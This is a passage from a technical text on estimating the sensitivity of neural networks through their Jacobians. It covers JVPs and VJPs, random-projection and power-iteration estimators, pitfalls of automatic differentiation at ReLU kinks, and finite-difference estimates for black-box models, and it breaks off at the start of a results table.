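Reverse mode first runs the network normally and records which ReLUs are on, then works backwards from the outputs. Setting u = (1, 0) selects f1, whose derivatives with respect to h1, h2 and h3 are 1, 0 and 9. The ReLUs are on, so they pass these numbers back unchanged. Both x1 and x2 affect f1 through h1 and h3, so the derivative of f1 with respect to each is 1 + 9 = 10. This gives the first row of the Jacobian, (10, 10). A second backward pass with u = (0, 1) gives the second row, (1, −1).

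A full Jacobian therefore takes one JVP per input coordinate or one VJP per output. The small network has two inputs and two outputs, so either method takes two passes. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, so it needs 3,072 forward-mode passes or 10 reverse-mode passes. Either kind of pass takes a small multiple of the computation in one ordinary run of the network. Reverse mode uses more memory because it must store the intermediate values until the backward pass uses them.

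The margin's gradient takes a single VJP, so anyone who only wants the margin's sensitivity at one input can stop here.

Forward mode is better when there are few inputs. Laurel and colleagues study how changes to the whole image, such as haze, a change of contrast or a rotation, affect an image classifier. They treat the strength of the change, for example the angle of rotation, as the input. The Jacobian then has one column, and a single forward pass computes it for all the class scores. In the rotation example, this Jacobian measures sensitivity to rotation only, and it can be small even when the Jacobian with respect to the pixels is large.

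### The functions in PyTorch and JAX

The two most widely used frameworks offer the same operations under nearly the same names.

| Task | PyTorch | JAX |
|---|---|---|
| One JVP | `torch.func.jvp` | `jax.jvp` |
| One VJP | `torch.func.vjp` | `jax.vjp` |
| Full Jacobian, column by column | `torch.func.jacfwd` | `jax.jacfwd` |
| Full Jacobian, row by row | `torch.func.jacrev` | `jax.jacrev` |
| The same calculation for each item of a batch | `torch.func.vmap` | `jax.vmap` |

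Both `vjp` functions run the network once and return a function that computes uᵀJ for any output direction u. Each additional row of J then needs only one more backward pass.

Computing Jacobians for a batch often wastes memory. Given 100 CIFAR-10 images at once, `jacrev` returns the derivative of every score of every image with respect to every pixel of every image. About 307 million numbers are returned, and 99% of them are zero because one image's scores don't depend on another image's pixels. Wrapping `jacrev` in `vmap` produces only the 3 million derivatives of each image's scores with respect to its own pixels. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) used this combination on two language models, for the parts that process each token separately.

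Computing a single VJP per image is even simpler. Hoffman and colleagues join the scores of all images into one long vector, take its dot product with a vector of output directions of the same length, and run one backward pass. The gradient with respect to each image's pixels is then that image's VJP.

Once the Jacobian J is in memory, the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and a singular value decomposition gives the spectral norm. For a network with m outputs, the spectral norm is also the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the m × m matrix JJᵀ. In the steep corner, JJᵀ has 200 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the spectral norm is √200 ≈ 14.14 and the Frobenius norm is √202 ≈ 14.21. This exact calculation should be the default for a classifier with ten classes. Estimates become worthwhile with a thousand classes, a language model's vocabulary,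 or a model whose output is as large as its input.

### Estimating the Frobenius norm by random projection

Hoffman and colleagues wanted to penalize the Jacobian norm during training, where one backward pass per class would be too slow. Their estimator needs only one vector-Jacobian product (VJP), along a random output direction.

Draw a vector u uniformly from the unit sphere in the m-dimensional output space. The VJP is uᵀJ, and its squared length is uᵀJJᵀu. To find the average of this number, consider the matrix uuᵀ. No direction is more likely than any other, so its average must be a multiple of the identity matrix I. Its trace is the squared length of u, which is 1, so the average is I/m. It follows that

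E‖uᵀJ‖² = tr(JJᵀ)/m = ‖J‖_F²/m,

where E denotes the average over u and tr the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Multiplying the squared length of the VJP by m therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the squared Frobenius norm, and averaging over several directions makes it more precise. To draw u, generate m independent normal random numbers and divide the resulting vector by its length.

The 2019 paper's displayed formula for averaging over several projections omits the factor m, which appears in the paper's derivation and algorithm. Without m, the estimated norm of a ten-class model is too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

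How large is the error? Hoffman and colleagues derive the variance of one projection:

Var = [2m/(m + 2)] tr((JJᵀ)²) − [2/(m + 2)] ‖J‖_F⁴

The first trace is the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. In the steep corner it is 200² + 2² = 40,004, and ‖J‖_F⁴ is 202² = 40,804. With m = 2 the variance is 40,004 − 40,804/2 = 19,602, so the standard deviation is 140, compared with 202 for ‖J‖_F², the quantity being estimated.

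With two outputs and u = (cos t, sin t), the estimate is 400 cos² t + 4 sin² t, which ranges from 4 to 400. About a third of all directions give less than half the true value. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the true value takes 48 projections, whereas two VJPs give the exact answer.

At (0.8, 0.3), by contrast, both singular values are √2, and every direction gives exactly 4. The error depends on how evenly the sensitivity is spread over output directions. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the relative variance of one projection (its variance divided by its squared mean) is 2(m/k − 1)/(m + 2), or roughly 2/k when m is large. A Jacobian with 50 equally sensitive directions therefore needs about 4 projections for a standard deviation of 10%, while one with a single dominant direction needs about 200. The need for 200 is the worst case, because Hoffman and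 colleagues prove that the relative variance is at most 2(m − 1)/(m + 2) for any network.

Other random directions can do better. If every entry of u is +1 or −1 at random, the average of uuᵀ is the identity itself, the factor m disappears, and only the off-diagonal entries of JJᵀ contribute to the variance. In the steep corner those entries are zero, so each of the four sign vectors gives exactly 202. The rows of a real classifier's Jacobian are seldom perpendicular, so this is partly luck. (Random input directions combined with JVPs work on the same principle.)

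Averaging over many inputs also reduces the error. In the 2019 experiments on handwritten digits, training with one projection per image and 100 images per step gave nearly the same accuracy and the same Jacobian norm as training with the exact matrix. Training with one projection took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training, and up to about twice as long for a larger network.

The estimator is much less suitable for finding a maximum, because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to come from an input whose norm was overestimated by chance. In the steep corner, a single projection can give 400 as an estimate of the squared norm, which implies a norm of 20, although the Frobenius norm there is 14.21. The largest estimate is therefore no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the true maximum. One remedy is to screen inputs with the projections and compute the exact norm at those with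 the largest estimates.

Taking the square root before averaging causes a smaller error in the other direction. In the steep corner, the roots of single projections average 12.9, about 9% below the true norm. It is better to average the squares and then take the root.

### Power iteration for the spectral norm

Power iteration searches for the input direction v that J stretches most, by alternating JVPs and VJPs:

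1. Draw a random v with the shape of the input and divide it by its length.
2. Compute u = Jv with a JVP. The length of u is the current estimate.
3. Compute w = Jᵀu with a VJP.
4. Replace v by w divided by its length, and return to step 2.

For v = (1, 0) in the steep corner, the first JVP is (10, 1), which has length 10.05. The VJP is 10 × (10, 10) + 1 × (1, −1) = (101, 99), which already points almost exactly along the diagonal. The next estimate is 14.1414, and the true norm is 14.1421.

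To see why this works, we can split v into components along the right singular vectors of J, which are perpendicular input directions that J stretches by the singular values σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ …, respectively. Each round multiplies v by JᵀJ, which multiplies the component along direction i by σi². The second component therefore shrinks by a factor of (σ2/σ1)² per round relative to the first. The error of the estimated norm depends on the square of the unwanted components, so it eventually shrinks by a factor of (σ2/σ1)⁴ per round. In the steep corner, the two factors are 1/100 and 1/10,000.

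If σ1 and σ2 are equal, as at (0.8, 0.3), v has no single direction to converge to, but every direction in their plane gives the right norm. Convergence is slow when many singular values lie slightly below the largest, and much faster when there is a clear gap below σ1. A random v in n dimensions has only about 1/√n of its length along the top direction, so the iteration must first increase that share. Getting within a small fraction e of the true norm takes roughly ln(n)/(4e) rounds in the worst case. With 3,072 inputs, this is about 40 rounds for 5% and 200 for 1%.

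Two studies from 2026 used different stopping rules. In *Expert-Data Alignment Governs Generation Quality in Decentralized Diffusion Models*, Villagra, Roy and colleagues (2026) estimated the spectral norm along the whole path an image generator takes as it turns noise into a picture in many small steps. They stopped after 10 iterations if the last one had changed the estimate by less than 0.5%, and otherwise continued for up to 20. Jaca and colleagues ran 50 iterations every time.

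A small change between rounds doesn't guarantee a small error. Suppose a Jacobian with 10,000 inputs has one singular value of 1 and all the others are 0.9. From a typical random start, the estimate after ten rounds is 0.90 and changes by only 0.03% per round, so the 0.5% rule would stop the iteration with a result 10% too low. The component along the top direction outweighs the others combined after about 22 rounds, and after 50 the error is negligible. This spectrum is contrived, but the real one isn't known in advance, so a sensible precaution is to run the iteration for several hundred rounds on a few inputs and check how far the estimates from shorter runs fall below those results.

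Stopping power iteration early can only make the estimate too low, since ‖Jv‖ never exceeds the spectral norm for any unit vector v. The largest estimate over many inputs is therefore a valid lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, even if power iteration has not converged at any of them. Apart from rounding, the estimate at each input never decreases from one iteration to the next.

The method is most useful when the Jacobian is too large to fit in memory. Jaca and colleagues applied it to self-attention, the part of a language model in which every token can influence later ones. The Jacobian of a self-attention layer has an entry for every pair of input and output numbers. For 1,000 tokens with 1,536 numbers each, that is 2.4 trillion entries, which would occupy more than 9 terabytes at 32-bit precision. Power iteration needs only a few vectors with 1.5 million entries each. The researchers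 found that every attention layer had a spectral norm above 1, which grew approximately with the square root of the number of tokens. These norms are for single layers, so they don't directly measure how sensitive the model's final output is to its input.

In this form, power iteration works only for Euclidean lengths. If the maximum norm is used for both inputs and outputs, the induced norm depends on every row of the Jacobian, so computing it generally takes one VJP per output.

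### Iterating with JVPs alone

Leaving out the VJP is an easy mistake. *Temporal Anchoring in Deepening Embedding Spaces* (Alpay, Kilictas and Alakkad, 2025) gives two routines in an appendix on attention layers. The routine for a fixed weight matrix W correctly alternates between multiplying by W and by its transpose. The routine for a Jacobian, given as pseudocode, computes a JVP, normalizes the result and uses it as the next direction, without applying the transpose.

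This loop multiplies v by J again and again, so the eigenvalues of J determine the result. When one eigenvalue has the largest absolute value, the loop normally converges to that absolute value, which can be far below the spectral norm. The matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) shows how far. Both its eigenvalues are 1, and its spectral norm is 10.1. Starting from v = (0, 1), the two procedures give:

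| Round | JVPs alone | JVPs and VJPs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 10.10 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 10.10 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 10.10 |

The faulty version is nearly right after the first round, and further rounds make it worse. In the steep corner of the small network, it converges to 10.84 instead of 14.14. At (0.8, 0.3) the Jacobian is symmetric and both versions give 1.414, so a test at that input would not expose the mistake.

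If the output has a different shape from the input, the faulty code usually stops with an error. In an attention layer or a diffusion model, the shapes match, so the code runs without an error. Alpay and colleagues take the largest result over a set of inputs as the sensitivity of each attention head, then use these sensitivities to test whether the layer as a whole shrinks differences between inputs. If the faulty code underestimates the sensitivities, a layer can pass the test even though it amplifies some differences.

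Eigenvalues describe what happens when a system's output repeatedly becomes its next input. For robustness to a single changed input, the relevant quantity is the largest singular value.

### What automatic differentiation returns at a kink

A ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, but software must return a number. According to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021), PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all return 0. For a single ReLU, any number from 0 to 1 is defensible because the slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. This justification can fail when several ReLUs reach zero at the same input.

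This happens in the first section's example, 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x), whose computed derivative at zero is 2 instead of 1. Just to the right of zero, the first ReLU is on and the second is off, so the derivative is 2 − 1 = 1. Just to the left, the first is off and the second is on, and the derivative is again 1. At zero, PyTorch treats both as off, a combination that occurs at no neighbouring input.

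The general reason is that the chain rule for the Clarke Jacobian is an inclusion, not an equality. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, illustrates this with |t| − |t|, which is always zero. The Clarke derivative of |t| at zero is the interval from −1 to 1. Choosing 1 for the first term and −1 for the second gives a derivative of 2, though the true derivative is 0. All the choices together give the interval from −2 to 2, which contains the correct value and many wrong ones.

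The computed derivative can be wrong by any amount. Bertoin and colleagues note that relu(x) + s(relu(−x) − relu(x) + x) equals relu(x) for every number s, since the expression in parentheses is always zero, but the computed derivative at x = 0 is s. With s = 1,000, a search for the largest norm would return 1,000 for a function whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

Automatic differentiation can also underestimate the norm. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) gives the example 2 relu(x) − ⅓ relu(−x), which has slope ⅓ to the left of zero and slope 2 to the right, but a computed derivative of 0 at zero. With an underestimate like this, a sampled maximum is still a valid lower bound.

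### When kinks matter in practice

Jordan and Dimakis proved that such wrong values cannot arise in networks in general position. For each ReLU, consider the set of inputs at which the number entering it is zero. A network with d inputs is in general position if each of these sets has dimension d − 1, any two of them meet only in dimension d − 2, and so on, so that more than d of them never meet at one point. The network for 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x) is not in general position because it has only one input, and the numbers entering two of its ReLUs are both zero at x = 0.

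The small network is in general position. Its three sets are the lines x1 + x2 = 0, x1 − x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1.9, and no more than two of them meet at any point. At (0.95, 0.95), where two of the lines cross, automatic differentiation treats h2 and h3 as off and returns a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), which is the true Jacobian of one of the four adjacent pieces. Its spectral norm is 1.414, but two of the other adjacent pieces have norm 14.14, so this valid value is a poor guide to the norm at nearby points.

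Almost all networks are in general position and random inputs almost never lie on a kink, but these results concern real numbers, and computers use a finite set of floating-point numbers. In *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) construct a program whose computed derivative is wrong at every number the machine can represent.

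Their results are reassuring for ordinary networks. If every neuron has its own bias (a trainable constant added to its input), automatic differentiation returns the true derivative wherever the network is differentiable and an element of the Clarke derivative everywhere else. The share of parameter settings at which the network is not differentiable is at most the number of kinks in its activation functions divided by the number of machine-representable values. For a million ReLUs, this bound is about 0.02% at 32-bit precision. At 16 bits there are only about 65,000 values, so the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. *Computation of Generalized Derivatives for Abs-Smooth Functions by Backward Mode Algorithmic Differentiation* (Baumgärtner and Bethke, 2024) likewise proves that standard tools are adequate for training dense ReLU networks.

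Both results are about derivatives with respect to the parameters and don't carry over to the input-output Jacobian. The function 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x) is again a counterexample. If each neuron has its own bias and all the biases are zero, the computed derivatives with respect to the parameters are valid Clarke derivatives, as Lee and colleagues prove, but the computed derivative with respect to x is still 2. This is because the biases can change independently, whereas a change in x moves the inputs of both ReLUs at once, in opposite directions.

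A ReLU's input is sometimes exactly zero in practice. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a digit classifier with three hidden layers and ran the whole dataset through each. They checked whether changing the ReLU's derivative at zero to 1 changed any training gradient. It did for all the sets at 16-bit precision, 40% at 32-bit and none at 64-bit, because rounding turns very small numbers into exact zeros. The experiment measured gradients with respect to the weights, but the input-output Jacobian also depends on the ReLU's derivative at these zeros.

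Most of these zeros should be harmless for a norm, because when a single ReLU is at its kink, the software just picks one of the two adjacent pieces. Networks that pair relu(z) with relu(−z), networks without biases, and inputs with round values need more care. For example, all four corners of the small network's square lie on kinks. At (1, 1) the computed gradient of the margin is (10, 10), with norm 14.14, slightly less than the 14.21 found just below the diagonal.

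Since kinks never raise the largest norm over a region, one can skip any input at which some ReLU receives exactly zero. Nazarov and colleagues prove that this is safe for nearly all networks used in practice. A simpler safeguard is to check only the input with the largest norm, by moving it a tiny random amount several times and recomputing the norm at 64-bit precision. At least some of the moved inputs will share the large norm if it is real, because a steep piece of the network's function has an interior, but none will share a spurious one.

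### Checks before trusting the number

Ordinary programming mistakes cause more wrong norms than kinks do. The most common mistake is leaving the network in training mode. In that mode, dropout randomly sets some hidden values to zero and enlarges the others to compensate. With a dropout rate of one half on the hidden values of the small network, the spectral norm in the steep corner can range from 0 to 28.3. Power iteration also has a second problem, because the JVP and the VJP may use different random choices and so belong to different matrices.

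Batch normalization rescales hidden values to a standard mean and variance. In training mode it takes the mean and variance from the current batch, which causes an error in the Jacobian because every image affects the scores of all the others. With a batch of two in a fully connected layer, each normalized value is +1 for one image and −1 for the other, almost regardless of the images, so the computed Jacobian is close to zero. In evaluation mode the layer uses fixed averages stored during training, so each image has its own Jacobian. In PyTorch, `model.eval()` switches both dropout and batch normalization to evaluation mode.

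Another mistake is to differentiate only part of the model. The generator that Villagra and colleagues studied blends the outputs of several diffusion models, using weights that also depend on the input. Halfway through the process, with two models active, the part of the Jacobian from the models had an average norm of 7.6, while the part from the changing weights had an average norm of 923. A program that treated the weights as constants would therefore miss most of the sensitivity. Villagra and colleagues separated the two parts deliberately, because the second was similar for all the blending methods they compared.

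A few quick tests catch most remaining errors:

- For random u and v, the number u·(Jv) from a JVP should equal (Jᵀu)·v from a VJP, up to rounding. In the steep corner, u = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0) give 1 both ways. Mismatched dropout choices fail this test.
- Power iteration should return 10.1 for the linear map with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1). A symmetric matrix is not a sufficient test.
- On a handful of inputs, or on a smaller model with the same code, the estimates should agree with the norms of an explicit Jacobian from `jacrev`.
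- An explicit Jacobian from `jacfwd` should match the one from `jacrev`. Disagreement points to a custom operation with a faulty derivative rule in one of the two modes.
- The exact Frobenius and spectral norms should satisfy the inequalities between them from the previous section.

None of these tests can detect a derivative rule that is wrong in the same way in both modes. Detecting such an error requires comparing the computed derivatives with how the network's outputs change at nearby inputs.

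## Estimating sensitivity by finite differences

A finite difference estimates a derivative from the outputs at two nearby inputs. For a network f, the difference (f(x + hv) − f(x)) / h approximates the Jacobian-vector product J(x)v, where v is a direction of length one and h is a small step. The length of this vector estimates how sensitive the output is to a small change in x along v.

The method needs only the model's outputs, so it can be used when the code and weights are hidden. For example, a company may offer a model over the internet that accepts an image and returns class scores. The model must return scores and not just a class label, because the label stays constant until the input crosses a decision boundary. The input must also allow small changes, which excludes a remote language model that accepts only text, since text cannot change by less than a character.

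Some models also contain operations without a useful derivative, such as JPEG compression or rounding. Suppose a program rounds both inputs of the small network to two decimals before the network reads them. Near (0.8, 0.3) the margin is 2·x2, so it becomes a staircase with steps 0.01 wide and 0.02 high. Automatic differentiation returns a slope of zero, which is correct almost everywhere and useless. A finite difference with a step of 0.001 gives either 0 or, if the step happens to cross a stair, 20. With a step of 0.1 it gives 2, the slope of the network behind the rounding. The step has to be much longer than a stair, and no step is short enough to give "the" derivative. (The Lipschitz constant of a staircase is infinite, because two inputs on either side of a jump can be arbitrarily close.)

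### The step that balances two errors

Let φ(h) be one output of the network at x + hv, so that φ′(0) is the derivative we want. For a smooth network, Taylor's theorem gives

φ(h) = φ(0) + φ′(0)h + ½φ″(0)h² + …

Subtracting φ(0) and dividing by h leaves φ′(0) plus an error of about ½φ″(0)h, the truncation error. It shrinks with the step. But computers store outputs with limited precision, and if each output can be wrong by up to e, the difference can be wrong by 2e and the quotient by 2e/h. This error grows as the step shrinks. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, add the two:

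forward-difference error ≤ ½|φ″|h + 2e/h, smallest at h = 2√(e/|φ″|)

Suppose the output is near 1 and the second derivative is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes numbers between 1 and 2 by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. The error in the estimated derivative can then reach 0.12 with a step of 10⁻⁶, almost all of it from rounding, and is 0.05 with a step of 0.1, almost all of it from truncation. The best step is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, where the error is at most 0.0005.

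A central difference uses one input on each side of x and divides φ(h) − φ(−h) by 2h. The terms with φ″ cancel, so the truncation error falls to about |φ‴|h²/6, and the rounding error is at most e/h. The total error bound is smallest when h is the cube root of 3e/|φ‴|. For the same output, with a third derivative of 1, this step is 0.0056 and the error is at most 0.000016. The best forward difference has an error bound about thirty times larger.

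The table repeats the calculation for other precisions, assuming the second and third derivatives both equal 1. Float16 uses more of its 16 bits to store digits than bfloat16, which covers a wider range of magnitudes. The last row describes an interface that rounds scores to four decimal places.

| Output precision | Largest rounding error | Best forward step | Error | Best central step | Error |
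|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0056 | 0.000016 |
| float16 | 0.0005 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.11 | 0.0064 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.23 | 0.026 |
| Four decimals | 0.00005 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.0014 |

These figures are optimistic because they include only the rounding of the final output, while a real network also rounds in every layer. Measured errors follow a similar pattern, though. In *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Mikulski and Uhl (2026) compared central differences with automatic differentiation on a randomly initialized network with four hidden layers. The error was V-shaped as a function of step size, with rounding error dominating at small steps and truncation error at large ones. In bfloat16 the best step was about 0.3,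 comparable to the whole range of inputs, and they concluded that the format has no usable range of step sizes. Anyone who can run the model locally should therefore switch to 32 or 64 bits before taking differences.

When an interface returns rounded scores, too small a step gives estimates that are easy to misread. Suppose the true slope is 1, the step is 10⁻⁵ and scores are rounded to four decimals. The score changes by a tenth of the rounding unit, so nine times out of ten both scores round to the same number and the estimate is 0, and the rest of the time it is 10. The average is correct, but someone looking for the largest sensitivity would report 10.

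Inputs also have limited precision. *Tools for Scientific Computing* (2021), a teaching text, points out that neither x nor x + h is stored exactly. Near 1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a step of 10⁻⁶ can be wrong by several per cent. Dividing by the difference between the stored inputs, instead of by the intended h, removes this error. Ordinary image files are much coarser because they store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one level makes a step of length 0.22.

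### Finding the step without knowing the curvature

The best step depends on φ″ or φ‴, which are harder to estimate than the derivative itself. Shi and colleagues avoid this with a ratio that compares the two errors directly:

r(h) = |φ(4h) − 4φ(h) + 3φ(0)| / (8e)

The weights cancel the value and slope of φ, leaving about 6φ″h² in the numerator. Rounding contributes at most 8e to the numerator, or 1 to the ratio. The step should therefore grow if the ratio is below 1.5, because rounding may dominate, and shrink if the ratio is above 6. The search multiplies or divides h by 4 until it has one step that is too small and one that is too large, then repeatedly takes the midpoint.

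In the 32-bit example, the search starts at a step of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, where the ratio (apart from rounding) is 1. Quadrupling the step raises the ratio to 16. The ratio is 6.25 at the first midpoint and 3.06 at the second, where the search stops with a step of 4.95 × 10⁻⁴, almost exactly the best one. The search has already computed φ(h) and φ(0), so the forward difference needs no further outputs.

If automatic differentiation is available, one can try many step sizes and keep the one whose estimate best matches the automatic derivative. Mikulski and Uhl try 50 step sizes between 10⁻⁶ and 0.1. They use the chosen size while training networks to solve differential equations, where the best step size changes as the network does. Updating it every 4,000 training steps worked as well as updating it at every training step, so it does not have to be exactly optimal.

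Random noise, such as the noise some services deliberately add to their scores, acts like rounding error but can be averaged out. If each output has independent noise with variance σ², the quotient has variance 2σ²/h², and averaging k repeated queries at each point divides this by k.

### Linear pieces and kinks

The Taylor argument assumes a smooth function, and a ReLU network is not smooth. Inside a linear piece, though, φ is a straight line and its higher derivatives are zero, so a finite difference has no truncation error. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the corresponding fact that a central difference in the weights equals the exact Jacobian-vector product as long as only one layer's weights change and no ReLU switches. Rounding is then the only error, so a longer step is better until it reaches a kink.

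In the small network, the direction (1, 1)/√2 points from (0.94, 0.94) to the steep corner. The derivative of the output at this point along this direction is √2 ≈ 1.41. Moving a distance of 0.014 in this direction switches on the ReLU h3.

| Step | Forward difference | Central difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.02 | 5.14 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 10.54 | 5.98 |
| 0.08 | 11.89 | 6.65 |

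Once the step passes the kink, the forward difference is 14.14 − 0.18/h, a weighted average of the two slopes. The central difference is closer to 1.41 only because half of its span lies on the flatter side, so it is not usefully more accurate here. Three outputs are enough to detect the problem. At a step of 0.05, the forward difference is 10.54 and the backward difference, from x − hv to x, is 1.41. On a ReLU network, a disagreement larger than rounding error means that at least one kink lies within the step.

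The adaptive search by Shi and colleagues was designed for smooth functions, but it also works on this example. Its ratio stays near zero until the point at 4h crosses the kink, so the search stops at a step of about 0.0035, a quarter of the distance to the kink. The forward difference is still correct at that step. In a direction without any kink, the search would keep enlarging the step forever, so the program needs an upper limit on the step size.

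The value 10.54 is a bad estimate of the derivative at (0.94, 0.94), but it is a valid lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant of the whole square, which is 14.14. In exact arithmetic, a difference quotient between two points of a convex region cannot exceed that region's local Lipschitz constant. The bound from the long step is seven times as high as the one from the correct derivative. It also reflects what an attacker can do more directly, since an attacker who can move the input by 0.05 gets the whole change in output, not the change that the slope at the start predicts.

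Nazarov and colleagues list comparing outputs at sampled pairs of nearby points as one of the most general ways to estimate the constant. One can also search for the pair with the largest quotient. With rounding, the bound for a single output holds after subtracting 2e/h from the quotient. This reduces the spurious 10 to 0 in the example with four decimals and changes almost nothing in the kink example.

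### Checking automatic differentiation

Finite differences can expose a derivative rule that is wrong in both modes, an error that the tests in the previous section miss. The check computes J(x)v by automatic differentiation for a few inputs x and random directions v, and compares it with central differences at several step sizes, preferably in 64-bit arithmetic. If the code is right, the discrepancy falls as the step shrinks and rises again only when rounding error dominates. On a ReLU network, the discrepancy is at rounding level for every step that crosses no kink. If the computed derivative is wrong by 1%, the discrepancy levels off at 1%.

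To check a VJP, choose an output direction u as well and compare (Jᵀu)·v with u·(f(x + hv) − f(x − hv))/(2h).

Automatic differentiation and finite differences can disagree even when the code is correct. The step may have crossed a kink, which would show up as a difference between the forward and backward differences. The input may also lie exactly on a kink. For example, at zero, automatic differentiation of 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x) returns 2, but both one-sided differences return the true slope, 1.

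For most networks, all the shifted inputs can go into a single batch. Mikulski and Uhl warn that this fails when the network mixes information between the examples in a batch, as batch normalization does in training mode, because each output then changes with the shifts to the other examples as well as its own. They found that the usual shortcut for automatic differentiation over a batch was wrong for the same kind of network, so comparing the two batched results is not a reliable check. If the mixing persists in evaluation mode, one has to shift one example at a time.

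### How many queries a norm takes

Estimating the full Jacobian by forward differences takes n + 1 queries, one at x and one for each of the n input coordinates. Central differences take 2n. The number of outputs does not affect these counts, because each query returns every output and perturbing one coordinate therefore gives a whole column of the Jacobian. A CIFAR-10 classifier needs 3,073 queries per image with forward differences or 6,144 with central differences, compared with ten backward passes. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels needs 150,529 or 301,056.

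The Frobenius norm takes far fewer. The random projection of the previous section also works with inputs and outputs exchanged. If v is a random direction of length one in the n-dimensional input space, then

E‖Jv‖² = ‖J‖_F²/n.

The Jacobian norm can be estimated by averaging the squared lengths of finite differences along several random directions, multiplying by n and taking the square root. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) uses the same projection, called the Hutchinson estimator, with exact Jacobian-vector products (JVPs) to compare a network's Jacobian with that of the system it models. Finite differences can replace the JVPs.

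The number of directions needed hardly depends on n and is about the same as for random output directions. With forward differences, estimating the squared norm with a standard deviation of 10% takes about 201 queries if one singular value dominates and 21 if ten are equal, instead of 3,073.

The drawback is greater sensitivity to rounding. If a single output has a gradient of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions, its derivative along a random direction is typically about 1/55, or 0.018. Errors of 0.0005, as in 32-bit arithmetic, are harmless, but an interface that rounds to four decimals can cause errors of 0.014, nearly as large as the derivative itself. Squaring makes these errors positive, so they do not cancel in the average, and the factor n then multiplies them. Longer steps and central differences help reduce the errors.

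*Ro-SOS* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2018) proposes the same kind of estimate for a network that finds the most prominent object in a picture, for use when the network's gradients are unknown. Its formula equates the gradient norm with the average over random directions, leaving out the factor n, so with directions of length one it would make the gradient norm for a 224 × 224 colour image 388 times too small. The paper also suggests taking the directions from a distortion of interest, such as JPEG compression. The average then measures how sensitive the network is to that distortion, which may be more useful in practice than either norm.

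Sometimes one has only a fixed collection of inputs and outputs and can't make new queries. For this case, *Estimating the Jacobian matrix of an unknown multivariate function from sample values* (Latrémolière, Narayanappa and Vojtěchovský) trains a second network to output the Jacobian. For each input a and each of its nearest neighbours b, the training loss compares F(b) − F(a) with the predicted Jacobian times b − a. The test functions had between two and five inputs. With thousands of inputs, even the nearest neighbours are usually far apart, and a handful of them gives no information about the derivative in most directions. The paper also explains why very close neighbours are a problem when the data are noisy, though it gives the variance of the difference quotient as 2σ²/h instead of 2σ²/h².

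### The best of many random directions

The largest result over many random directions is a good estimate of the spectral norm when the network has two inputs, but a very poor one when it has thousands.

Suppose the Jacobian has rank one, so that the change in output depends only on the component of the input change along a unit vector g. If the spectral norm is 1, a finite difference along a random unit direction v gives |g·v|. In 3,072 dimensions, g·v is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√3072 = 0.018. The largest |g·v| among 1,000 random directions is typically about 3.4 standard deviations, or 0.06, which is 6% of the norm. Trying more directions hardly helps, because the probability that one random direction recovers even half of the norm is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰.

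When only the model's outputs are available, averaging the squares of the same 1,000 results is a much better use of the queries than taking the maximum. Their mean square times 3,072 estimates the squared Frobenius norm, which equals the squared spectral norm for a matrix of rank one. After taking the square root, the error is about 2%. For a model with ten outputs, the two norms can differ by a factor of at most about 3.2, so averaging still estimates the spectral norm to within about that factor.

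Zhang and colleagues tested the maximum on their Fisher matrix F, built from randomly generated numbers with 10,000 input dimensions. The largest of 1,000 results fell short of the top eigenvalue by 99.8% with 10 classes, 99.5% with 100 and 97.2% with 1,000. The eigenvalue scales with the square of a Jacobian norm, so a result that falls 99.8% short recovers about 4% of the norm. They call the procedure Hutchinson's algorithm, but Hutchinson's estimator averages the results to estimate the trace. Their convergence theorem is correct but of little practical use, because the number of samples it requires is inversely proportional to the chance that a single sample comes close to the top eigenvalue.

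If gradients are available, F can be replaced by a small matrix that has the same top eigenvalue and one row and column per class. With 10 classes, random directions are much more likely to come close to the best one, and the error fell from 99.8% to 14%. With 1,000 classes it was still 74%. Random signs work well for estimating averages but did poorly here. In a test with ten classes, 10,000 draws left an error of 59%, compared with 10% for normally distributed numbers. Ten signs allow only 512 different directions, not counting reversals, so further draws soon repeat old ones.

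Without gradients, Zhang and colleagues have to search the full input space. For each random direction v, they take central differences of the log-probabilities with a step such as 0.001, square them, and average over the classes, weighted by predicted probability. This gives vᵀFv, and they use the largest value across the directions as the estimate. They compare this estimate with the gradient-based value for a ResNet18 on two image datasets.

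| Images | With gradients | From outputs alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
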